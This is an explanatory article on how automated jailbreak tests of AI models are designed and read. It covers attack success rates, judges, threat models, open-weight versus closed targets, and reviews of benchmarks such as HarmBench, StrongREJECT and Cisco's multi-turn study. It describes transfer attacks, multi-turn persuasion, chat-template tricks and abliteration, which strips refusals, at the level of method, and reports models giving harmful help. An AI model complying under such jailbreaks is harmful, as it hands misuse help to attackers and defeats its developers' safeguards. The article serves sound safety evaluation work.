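# Automated jailbreak testing of open-weight and closed AI models: choosing targets and attacks, and reading the results

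## How an automated jailbreak test works

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. People found the first jailbreaks by trying one wording after another by hand, which is slow. In an automated jailbreak test, a program takes a list of harmful requests, disguises each one using known methods, sends the disguised requests to a model and counts how often it returns a harmful answer.

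A current example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain words and then in disguise. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Following a single request through the test helps show how such figures are produced.

### One request through the loop

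In a simple, harmless example, a tester gives a chat model a made-up password and instructs it never to reveal the password to anyone. A plain request for the password stands in for the harmful request.

The tester first sends the request unchanged, and most models will decline. This baseline is needed to distinguish what the attack achieved from what the model would have provided without it.

The next step is the attack, a procedure that turns the plain request into a different input with the same aim. It may change the story around the request, its language or its layout (attack families have their own section). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this as a transformation of a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. They also allow for attacks that change the model's settings instead of the prompt's wording, such as the standing instructions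 the model receives before the conversation or how random its answers are.

The disguised request then goes to the target, which is the model or deployed system under test in one stated configuration. The configuration matters because it can change the measured success rate: Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing only the length at which a tester cuts off the answers could move that rate by up to 30%, at least with the crude text-matching judges of earlier work.

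The target produces an answer, and a judge decides whether the attacker got what they wanted. For the password, the judge could check whether the string occurs in the answer, but the testers must also decide in advance how to score a model that spells it backwards, gives half of it, or confidently invents a wrong one. Real harmful requests raise the same questions, but they are harder to settle. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success even if the result would not work, such as a program with errors, because they want to separate a model's willingness from its ability. Under that rule, the invented password counts as a success for the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead score how specific and convincing the answer is, so a model that agrees and then offers only vague filler gets zero.

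Most tests now use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, since human experts cannot read many thousands of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated judges and notes that they use different definitions of success. The choice of judge can largely determine the score. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report one attack that scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

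The final step is to count, over many requests and usually several attacks.

The password's secrecy depends on an instruction the model has just received, whereas a real test probes what developers trained into the model or built around it. Maple and colleagues exclude the extraction of hidden instructions from their benchmark because they treat it as a different kind of attack.

### Attack success rate and pass rate

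Suppose the tester now has 50 such secrets, each with its own request. The plain requests extract 2 of them. One attack, with one try per request, extracts 10. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which the judge decides the attack succeeded, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The pass rate is the remaining share, on which the target resisted the attack, here 80%. The plain requests give a baseline ASR of 4%, so the attack added 16 percentage points.

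Reports use either number, under various names. Maple and colleagues use both in one document, with a chart of safe-response rates, where high is good, and a table of unsafe-response rates, where high is bad. Their 18.65% unsafe rate is the same result as an 81.35% safe rate. A reader who sees "20%" without a label should therefore first check whether a high number is good or bad. A pass rate also differs from a refusal rate, because a model can protect the password without refusing, for instance by changing the subject.

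A second ambiguity is whether the percentage is a share of answers or of requests. Suppose the tester runs four attacks on each of the 50 requests, which makes 200 answers, and 30 of these reveal a secret. That is 15% of answers. But the 30 successes might fall on 24 different requests, in which case at least one attack succeeded on 48% of requests. Both figures are called ASR, so the counting rule has to be stated next to the number. Maple and colleagues count answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many jailbreak studies count goals met, and that the word "attack" in the name obscures this.

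Maple and colleagues define the Resilience Gap as the safe-response rate at baseline, without an attack, minus the safe-response rate under attack. In their test it averaged 7.57 percentage points. Such percentages are easier to interpret as counts of answers. Eight models each answering 264 requests give 2,112 baseline answers, and 11.08% of those is 234. Each of the eleven kinds of harm has 24 requests, which give 192 baseline answers, so the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents three answers.

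The gap can also be negative. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models might be robust to the attack, but they might also have failed to interpret the disguised request, or the judge might have failed to interpret the answer. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right, so a low ASR should not be taken as proof of strong safeguards.

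### What a tester can see and change

The tester's access determines how much of the target they can see and change. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download. A tester who runs it on their own machines can see the probability it gives to each possible next word, the intermediate values of the computation, and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. Some attacks require gradients. The tester can also keep the version fixed, write the standing instructions, control the randomness of the output and, most importantly, retrain the model. Souly and colleagues included Dolphin as a target, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B whose makers had removed its safety tuning through further training. They needed it because few of their jailbreaks worked on the other three targets, and it is hard to check a judge with almost no successful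 attacks to score.

With a closed model, the tester sends text and gets text back. Some developers also let the tester set the instructions or the randomness, and some interfaces return word probabilities. The leaderboard of JailbreakBench, another shared benchmark, records access to word probabilities as a separate, intermediate level. The tester can't see the weights, any filters or any hidden instructions, and the developer can change all of these between runs. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried a popular handwritten jailbreak that succeeded on 90% of requests with the open model Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched that particular text, which a developer can't do for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

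To use an attack that needs gradients against a closed model, the tester develops the attack text on an open model and then sends it to the closed one. This is called a transfer attack. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, one gradient-based method succeeded on 80% of requests with Vicuna. The texts it found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. The low GPT-4 result reflects the limits of transferring an attack as much as GPT-4's own resistance.

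The tester can also use less access than the model offers. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, but only by sending prompts through a commercial hosting service, with a single message per try. They had selected ten models, but two dropped out when the service changed its catalogue. They left out closed models because the terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, and because they wanted control over who keeps a copy of the prompts. Because the test used only prompts, their 18.65% result covers what someone can get by typing into these models, but not what someone could get by downloading and retraining them.

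### The layers of safeguards

When a company puts the password model behind a public website, the disguised request may first go through an input filter, a separate program that can block it. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because of its safety tuning. A monitor may check the model's reasoning before any answer goes out, and an output filter may scan the answer for the password. Over time, the company can also watch each account's traffic for suspicious patterns and ban the user.

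*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors of the model's reasoning as the safeguards around leading models. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which change the model, from system-level defences, which are added around an unchanged model. A downloaded model comes with only model-level defences unless whoever runs it adds others. Testing open weights alone therefore measures the model's safety tuning, while testing a closed product measures all its defences together. Because the tester of a closed product usually sees only whether an attack succeeded, the result seldom shows which defence stopped a failed attack.

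Developers can combine several kinds of safety tuning. Refusal training teaches the model to recognise and decline unsafe requests; *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes it as the most common approach. Another kind trains the model to give safe partial answers, rewarding it for being as helpful as the safety limits allow and penalising unsafe output according to its severity. A third teaches the model to reason through a written policy before it answers. Filtering the training data removes dangerous material before the model can learn it, so a model that does comply with an unsafe request has less harmful information to provide.

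*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the partial-answer method, describes training in which the model also reasons over written policies, so the kinds of training overlap in practice. In OpenAI's comparison of its own models, GPT-5, which it trained this way, was safer than the older o3 on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe.

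These kinds of tuning produce different responses, which affects the count of successful attacks. When asked for the password, a refusal-trained model replies that it cannot help. A model trained for partial answers might explain how password resets work without revealing the password. A model that was never given the password might agree at once and guess. None of the three has leaked anything, but a judge that checks only for refusal phrases would count the second and third as successful attacks.

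### A short history, and why it no longer suffices

Automated jailbreak testing began in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find reliable jailbreaks by itself. Their program used small open models to develop strings of text that also worked on closed chatbots, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Many more automated attacks followed, and nearly every paper measured success in its own way; Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups. Three shared benchmarks from 2024 aimed to standardize testing. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open, using 510 harmful requests. StrongREJECT supplied 313 requests and a judge that scores how useful an answer is. JailbreakBench paired 100 harmful requests with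 100 harmless ones on the same topics, to catch models that refuse everything, and tested four targets, two of them small open models. Much of this work used small open models because they are cheap to run and every kind of attack can be tried on them, although StrongREJECT relied on larger and closed models.

Much from that period is still in use, especially the definitions, but the old packages are inadequate for testing a 2026 system. HarmBench tested only model-level defences, so its results reveal little about a product that adds filters and monitors. The requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public, so developers can train against them. Maple and colleagues also could not always reproduce the attacks' published success rates, partly because newer models resist older attacks and partly because the original studies defined success more loosely.

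Tests of the strongest closed systems also need a different measure, such as how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026 it ran the same automated attacks, using several hundred thousand prompts, against four leading models. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. With expert attackers, the number of universal jailbreaks found for some of the models rose about tenfold.

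## Stating the question and choosing the models to test

FAR.AI's $58 and MLCommons' 18.65% both describe how well models resist jailbreaks, but they measure different things. FAR.AI asked how cheaply an attacker could find one reusable attack on a given product, while MLCommons asked how often popular open models fail on a fixed list of requests. A tester has to choose such a question before picking any model or attack. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to start with why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but this advice applies equally to jailbreak tests.

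### What the test is for

If the only question is whether a model's safeguards can fail at all, one confirmed success answers it. The tester can try anything, drop attacks that aren't working and concentrate on the request the model seems least likely to refuse. But this kind of search doesn't produce a success rate. If one team finds ten failures in a week and another team finds two in a different model, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the teams. If a team finds no failures in a week, that shows only that this team didn't find one with that much effort.

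A developer about to replace a model has a narrower question, which is whether the new version is worse than the old one in any area. The tester should use the same requests, attacks, judge and number of tries for both versions, and should break the results down, because a change in one area may not show in the total. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July figures, compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. Attacks assembled by an expert included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many or more, so a tester who looked only at biology would have reported that the problem was fixed.

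A change can also show up in a single type of attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a persuasion attack that gets one try and no feedback succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, where it did almost as well as a full search through many candidate attacks. The study marks attack families it did not run against a model as "not run", so that readers don't mistake them for scores of zero.

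Repeating a test exactly doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between model versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in the new version's training data. The procedure is unchanged, but the new score no longer measures the same thing. A private set of requests that the developer has never seen gives some protection.

Evaluators who rank different models must also decide whether every model should face the same attacks. Under the International Network's guidance, they should always score answers the same way, but how they elicit those answers depends on the goal. Using identical jailbreaks shows how models respond to those particular attacks, while using the most effective jailbreak for each model shows what a persistent attacker could get. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took the second approach in its *Assessment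 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model. For the malicious cyber requests, it tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. The two approaches can produce different rankings, since *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that the strongest attack was not the same for every target.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published a ranking claim about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. Small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But the result covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the models would compare under a search tailored to each.

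To rank attacks, the tester keeps the targets fixed and gives every attack the same resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) allows every technique within a group the same number of queries to the target, because real attackers pay for each query and risk detection each time. Without such a rule, the winning attack may just have had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a comparison in which one method got 392 answers per request and the other got one.

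A decision on release is harder, because someone has to connect the ASR to harm before judging it dangerous or acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this by feeding the results of safeguard tests into a model of "uplift", the extra ability to do harm that people would gain from the AI system. The paper presents this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warns that very cautious assumptions could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. If a model fails FAR.AI's more modest Minimal Standard, attackers can readily jailbreak it and publicly described defences would have protected it. Failing can give a developer a reason to delay a release, but passing isn't enough reason to go ahead, because the standard leaves out many attacks and kinds of harm.

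The last case is an organisation choosing a model to deploy. It needs results for the configuration it will run and the people who will use it, and published benchmarks may cover neither. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant to support purchasing, release decisions or reports to regulators must state why each attack and kind of harm is included or excluded, and what remains uncovered. CAISI's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists organisations that deploy AI among the main readers of its draft guidance, which also begins with objectives.

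### What an attack success rate estimates

All these decisions except the search for any failure depend on comparing a rate with another rate or with a threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical clinical trial to explain what can go wrong. After three years, 40% of the patients on standard care are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. Saying that the new treatment had the higher survival rate describes what happened in the trial. Saying that it would also help other patients is an inference about a wider population. Calling it superior is a judgement that also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

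If the 65% had been survival after two years, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid, because the two numbers would estimate different things. No competent medical study would compare such numbers, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies commonly do.

Their remedy is to write down a threat model before testing. It has three parts:

- The success criteria, *s*, define which answers count as a success for the attacker. This is the ideal rule, as an expert would apply it without error. The judge in the actual test only approximates it.
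- The distribution of requests, *D*, is the population of harmful requests the test is about. The tester's list is a sample that stands for it.
- The attack conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's access, information and resources, including whether they develop the attack on the target itself or on another model.

Once the tester has fixed all three, the chance that an attack succeeds is a definite quantity, although nobody knows its value. For one attack and one answer per request, it is

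α = Pr [ *s*( *L*( τ(*P*) ), *P* ) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from *D*.

Here *P* is a harmful request, τ is the attack's transformation of it, *L* is the target, and *s* returns 1 if the answer counts as a success. The ASR is the tester's estimate of α, based on a finite list of requests and a fallible judge. In the password example, an attack extracted 10 of 50 secrets, an ASR of 20%, but another 50 secrets of the same kind could easily have given 14% or 26%.

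A different counting rule, such as requiring only one success in several answers, changes α itself. Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities that are all called attack success rate. The quantities differ in how many attempts count, whether the same attack must be used for all requests, and whether the attacker tuned the attack on the same requests used for scoring.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires the two underlying probabilities to be comparable in a way that bears on the claim. Measurement validity requires each ASR to be a sound estimate of its probability.

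A test question can easily become incoherent if it doesn't specify the distribution of requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that had it build working software exploits step by step without the malicious framing. The question "How well does this model refuse cyber misuse?" therefore has two very different answers, depending on which requests the tester means. Comparing how one model handles different kinds of harm is also risky because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison does make sense if both sets of requests reflect what users really send.

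Validity can also fail when a list includes requests that are not harmful, or when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Using the same procedure everywhere doesn't ensure validity, and sometimes the procedure has to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a Canadian system for toxic speech, where the definition must be the same in English and French but the test material has to suit each language.

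They do not ask all this of every exercise. Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, serves only as what they call an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without estimating a rate. The two conditions start to matter when a team goes from listing the ways it broke a model to claiming that one model breaks more easily than another.

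### Choosing the panel of targets

The claim also determines which models to test. Even a question about one model usually requires testing others for comparison, because there is no fixed standard for judging whether a single ASR is high or low.

Testers can test either the product that users get or the bare model. Timm and colleagues tested closed models through their developers' interfaces, with any defences the developers had added in place. Their results support claims about what a user could get from those services in June and July 2026, whereas a test of a bare model supports claims only about its training. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added safeguards to do better than bare models, and better still when the underlying model is itself resilient, but they have not yet tested this with their benchmark. In one report, CAISI ran closed models with system-level safeguards off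 to find out what the models could do, and ran the public versions to test the safeguards.

Testing the previous version as well can support a claim about change, provided the rest of the test stays the same and can detect a difference. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their counts cannot show whether the newer models are more resistant to jailbreaks. Finding out would require harder attacks or a finer measure.

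An upper reference is a model with little or no safety tuning, used to show how high the ASR can go with the same requests, attacks and judge. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to do both. An "abliterated" model is an instruction-tuned model whose refusals someone has removed, typically by finding and suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing. A base model can be a poor upper reference because it may fail to answer a request only because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. An abliterated copy of the target is usually more informative.

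Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests to the target and 60% of requests to its abliterated copy. Although the copy refuses almost nothing, the attack still fails on 40% of requests, perhaps because the model lacks the knowledge, the disguise garbles the request or the judge is too strict. The target's 70% pass rate therefore overstates the effect of its safety tuning. The same comparison could help explain why some models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. If an abliterated copy also gives fewer unsafe answers under attack, the disguise is probably confusing the model.

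Testers should check such copies before relying on them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tried six sensitive prompts on two official models and their abliterated copies. The official models refused all or nearly all of the prompts, while the copies refused between 0% and 17%. One copy came with a different chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. The researchers threw out that run and repeated it with the original template. Otherwise they might have attributed an effect of the formatting to the missing refusals.

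A lower reference is a model known to resist the kind of attack in the suite. If its ASR is unexpectedly high, the tester should suspect a lax judge or a change in the model before concluding that the attacks are unusually strong. Results from Timm and colleagues suggest Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as candidates, though those results cover only attacks fixed in advance. This limit matters because *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that attacks that adapt to the target were the most successful against Fable 5. If both the target and the lower reference score near zero, the tester can say that the target withstood these attacks, but not that the two models are equally robust.

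To learn why models differ, the tester needs to compare models that differ in only one respect. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) uses a family of small models of identical size. One was trained on unfiltered data and another only on data rated safe. Further versions add harmful passages rewritten as educational text, then labels that mark harmful material, then example refusals. If two adjacent versions behave differently, that is good evidence about the effect of the one change between them. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model doesn't provide this evidence, because they differ in almost everything.

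Real pairs of models seldom differ in only one way. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares an aligned model with its abliterated descendant, using the same prompts, software and scoring. It calls this a matched comparison but not a perfectly isolated experiment, because the descendant is a public release and removing its refusals may have changed other parts of the model. Related models with the same score can also differ in ways the test doesn't measure. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), all the models had a low ASR after safety tuning. The researchers then trained them further on harmless maths problems. The models trained on safety material from the start stayed robust, while those that had only later safety tuning lost much more of their resistance. For anyone who plans to adapt an open model, the ASR after adaptation is therefore the one to compare.

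Models used to develop the attacks should stay off the panel, because an attack tends to work unusually well on the model it was developed on. Maple and colleagues barred any model used to build the attacks or judge the answers, but they included one by mistake because the hosting service listed it under a slightly different name. They kept it and calculated how much this could have raised its overall attack success rate, *R*. The affected attack was one of eleven with roughly equal weight. If it had succeeded every time, removing it would lower *R* by (1 − *R*)/10, or 6 percentage points for a model with a rate of 40%. They now plan to compare the underlying model files instead of the names.

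A claim about a class of models also needs a rule for choosing which members to test. Maple and colleagues ranked the chat models on one hosting service by downloads over the past month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The rule keeps testers from choosing models that suit their argument, and it supports claims about popular models on that service, but it can't make up for a small sample. The smaller models' share of safe answers fell by about 21 percentage points under attack, far more than the panel average, but the panel included only three smaller models, and Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

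### A hospital writes down its question

Suppose a hospital wants a chat assistant for patients on its website. It can run an open model on its own servers or pay for a closed service, and wants to know which is harder to misuse. Published results don't settle this, so the hospital plans its own test. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers weapons and cyberattacks, which are not the hospital's main worry. MLCommons covers self-harm and privacy, but withholds each model's results for particular harms because it cannot yet give their margins of error.

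| To write down | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which assistant to put on the patient website |
| Claim | Set up as the hospital would run them, one assistant gives harmful answers to fewer of these requests than the other |
| Attacker | A visitor with a browser who copies jailbreaks from the internet and cannot reach the weights, filters or standing instructions |
| Success | An answer with usable help for the harmful request, whatever warnings come with it |
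| Requests | 200, on self-harm, misuse of prescription drugs and other people's private information |
| Targets | The open model behind the filters the hospital would install; the closed service with the settings the hospital would use |
| References | The open model without filters; an abliterated copy of it |
| Conditions | The same ten published attacks, one answer to each, the same judge, the same two weeks; a request counts once if any attack succeeds |
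| Left out | Changes to the weights, long conversations, bad medical advice in ordinary use |

The hospital leaves specialised advice out of its jailbreak tests, as Maple and colleagues do in their benchmark. Their standard allows full answers on medical topics as long as the model adds a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. The hospital should still test for bad medical advice, but with the ordinary questions patients ask.

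Now suppose the tester takes a shortcut and runs the open model without its filters. The attacks succeed on 60 of the 200 requests, or 30%. Against the closed service, with its filters on, they succeed on 12, or 6%. The hospital's managers read that the closed model is five times as safe.

The tester then installs the filters the hospital had planned to use and runs the open model again. The filters stop the attacks on 50 of the 60 requests, leaving 10 of 200, or 5%. The closed service no longer has a clear lead, because the remaining difference of two requests in 200 is too small to rank the assistants. These numbers are invented, but all of them could be accurate measurements made with the same requests, attacks and judge. The first comparison was still incoherent because it compared the success probability of attacks on a model alone with that of attacks on a model plus its filters, much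 like comparing two-year with three-year survival.

The 30% would still be the right figure for a hospital with nobody to install and maintain filters, because it would be choosing between a bare model and a protected service. A hospital that does install filters should also send both assistants some harmless questions. A filter that stops 50 attacks may also block a patient's question about how much paracetamol is safe to take.

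CAISI faced a similar asymmetry in its study of GLM-5.2. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers and reached the closed ones through online interfaces, with the public safeguards on. It warned that the open models might give different results through their developers' own interfaces or another host's, especially in safeguard tests. It also treated its results for open models as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals. That possibility matters much less to the hospital than to a government worried about who downloads the model, because the hospital's visitors can only send the model text.

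## Testing open-weight models

A hospital and a government could need different tests of the same open-weight model. The hospital needs to know how the model behaves as released, which can be tested by sending jailbreak prompts to the unaltered model. Those prompts reveal little about how much protection remains after someone downloads the model's files and changes them, which is what the government needs to know.

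Both tests start with a record of exactly what the tester ran. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses nearly every setting, so the record has to be longer than for a closed product.

### Recording the configuration

Two testers can both report results for "Qwen3-32B" even though they tested noticeably different targets. The name identifies a set of files, but the answers also depend on the software used with them, and hosting companies make their own choices about that software.

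| Setting | How it can change the result | How to pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Updates, retrained copies and re-uploads often share a name | Record the source, the version and a checksum, a short code computed from the files themselves |
| Numerical precision | Hosts often round the parameters to save memory, and the rounded model can answer differently | Record the format; rerun a sample of requests at the developer's own precision |
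| Chat template | Safety tuning may work reliably only in the format the developer trained with | Save the full text that reaches the model, hidden markers included |
| System prompt | These standing instructions can make a model more or less cautious, and some software inserts a default | Save the wording, or note that there was none |
| Reasoning setting | Many models can reason at length before answering, and harmful material can appear there instead of in the answer | Record the level, and whether the judge reads the reasoning |
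| Host | Software, default settings and length limits differ between companies | Name the host and the dates; rerun a sample elsewhere |
| Added filter | A block by the host can look like a refusal by the model | Ask the host, then compare with a run on the tester's own machine |

Rounding might leave one model's refusals intact and weaken another's, so a tester who has to use a rounded version should measure how rounding affects that model's refusals.

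A tester can easily get the chat template wrong without noticing. Developers do safety tuning on text formatted with the template's hidden markers, and the model's refusals can depend on that format. *ChatBug* (2024) showed that deliberate departures from the template could get past a model's safety tuning. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that adding one character was sometimes enough, and suggested that the very specific formats used in tuning might explain why. Both papers studied attacks on models that are now old, but a tester can make the same kind of change by accident, for instance by loading a related model's template.

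Such a mistake can raise or lower the ASR. Suppose the hospital's 200 plainly worded requests get 6 harmful answers with the right template (these numbers, like the hospital's others, are invented). With a slightly wrong template they get 40, because the prompts no longer match the format in which the model was trained to refuse. With a badly wrong template they get 2, because most answers are gibberish, which the judge counts as safe. A tester who looked only at the ASR would call the same model unsafe with the slightly wrong template and very safe with the badly wrong one.

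A jump in harmful answers to the plain requests, without any attack, suggests a problem with the set-up. A few dozen harmless questions also help to catch the error. If the model rambles, prints its own formatting markers or goes on to write the user's next message, the template is probably wrong. The surest check is to print the exact string that reaches the model and compare it with the developer's published format.

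A hidden filter usually makes the model look safer than it is. In the hospital's earlier test, attacks succeeded on 60 of 200 requests when the open model ran without filters. Suppose the tester repeats the run through a commercial host to save time, and only 36 succeed. Of the requests that used to succeed, 24 now get the same one-sentence reply almost instantly. A tester who didn't read the answers might put the difference down to chance, because the weights have the same name. Identical wording, unusually fast replies, empty answers and error codes all suggest that something other than the model stopped the request. To confirm this, the tester can send those requests to an unrelated model on the same host. If that model gives the same sentence, the host is almost certainly blocking them.

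Whether the 36 is a mistake depends on which system the claim is about. If the hospital plans to use that host, the filter is part of the target and 18% is the right figure, at least until the host changes the filter. If the hospital plans to run the model on its own servers, the right figure is 30%.

### How the unaltered model behaves

Zico Kolter made the case for testing default behaviour in December 2026, when Gray Swan, the AI safety company he co-founded, launched a public tracker of test results. He said that someone who plans to host an open model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in", according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by iAfrica. Most people who deploy an open model don't want to remove its safeguards, and their users can't. For these deployers, the model's own behaviour determines how many attacks the added filters have to stop. The hospital's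 filters stopped five out of six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which cut the success rate from 30% to 5%. If they caught the same share with a model that failed on only 10% of requests, fewer than 2% would get through.

In November 2025, the networking company Cisco published a test of this default behaviour. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with Cisco's own commercial testing product. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private database, with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attack messages and adapted them to the replies. It used five strategies to pursue 96 harmful aims, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had achieved its aim.

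| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

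The average ASR rose from 13.11% in the single-turn test to 64.21% in the multi-turn test. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, although in their own figures it ranges from 1.7- to 8.5-fold. They attribute it to the models failing to maintain their defences over a long conversation. That may be right, but the tests also differed in other ways. The multi-turn attacker could react to a refusal and try again, while the single-turn prompts were fixed in advance and got one answer each. The two tests also used different lists of harmful aims. A fairer test of the effect of conversation would give a single-turn attacker the same aims and the same number of tries.

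The number of conversations is also unclear. The report gives 499 "across all models", which would mean about 62 per model and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either side of Gemma's 25.86%. More likely, 499 is the number per model, because 96 aims times five strategies is 480, and the report's figure of 94.78% for one strategy against Mistral Large-2 requires at least 115 conversations. With 499 per model, the margin for Gemma would be about 4 points.

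The judge is a bigger worry, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is older and weaker than most of the models it graded, and it had steered the conversations itself. Chang and colleagues say this double role made the assessment objective, but they report no comparison with human graders and warn in a disclaimer of false positives and false negatives. They also define failure more broadly than helping with a harmful request. Revealing hidden instructions counts, and the tests cover 102 kinds of threat, including misinformation. The 92.78% therefore does not measure the chance that Mistral Large-2 helps someone build a weapon.

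Cisco ran some models through online interfaces and others on local machines, without listing which, and treated any existing guardrails as unknown. A host's filter could have lowered some of the rates. Cisco also sells the kind of protection its report recommends, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

Even so, a weak judge is unlikely to account for all of the difference between the success rates of 40% for GPT-OSS-20b and 93% for Mistral Large-2. The strategy mattered much less than the model. All five strategies succeeded 89% to 95% of the time against Mistral Large-2 and 36% to 43% of the time against GPT-OSS-20b. A deployer can reasonably conclude that a good single-turn result gives little assurance about long conversations, and that some of these models need much more added protection than others. The developers partly acknowledge this in their documentation. Mistral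 states that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta leaves it to those who build on Llama to tailor its safety.

Gemma's first place is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on alignment, but this version of Gemma has only 1 billion parameters, while the next smallest model, Phi-4, has 14 billion. A model that small may lose track of a ten-turn conversation or be unable to produce what the attacker wants, and the judge would count either as a pass. Gemma's single-turn result was only fifth best of the eight, which doesn't suggest unusually strong refusals. Running the same attacks against an abliterated copy would help to show whether Gemma is refusing or just isn't capable enough to comply. Chang and colleagues recommend comparing different sizes within one family.

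Models can help with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. In a 2026 pilot study, counter-terrorism researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. They sent each request once, in plain words, without following up. They counted an answer as real help if it went beyond what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time, and about a third of the answers did.

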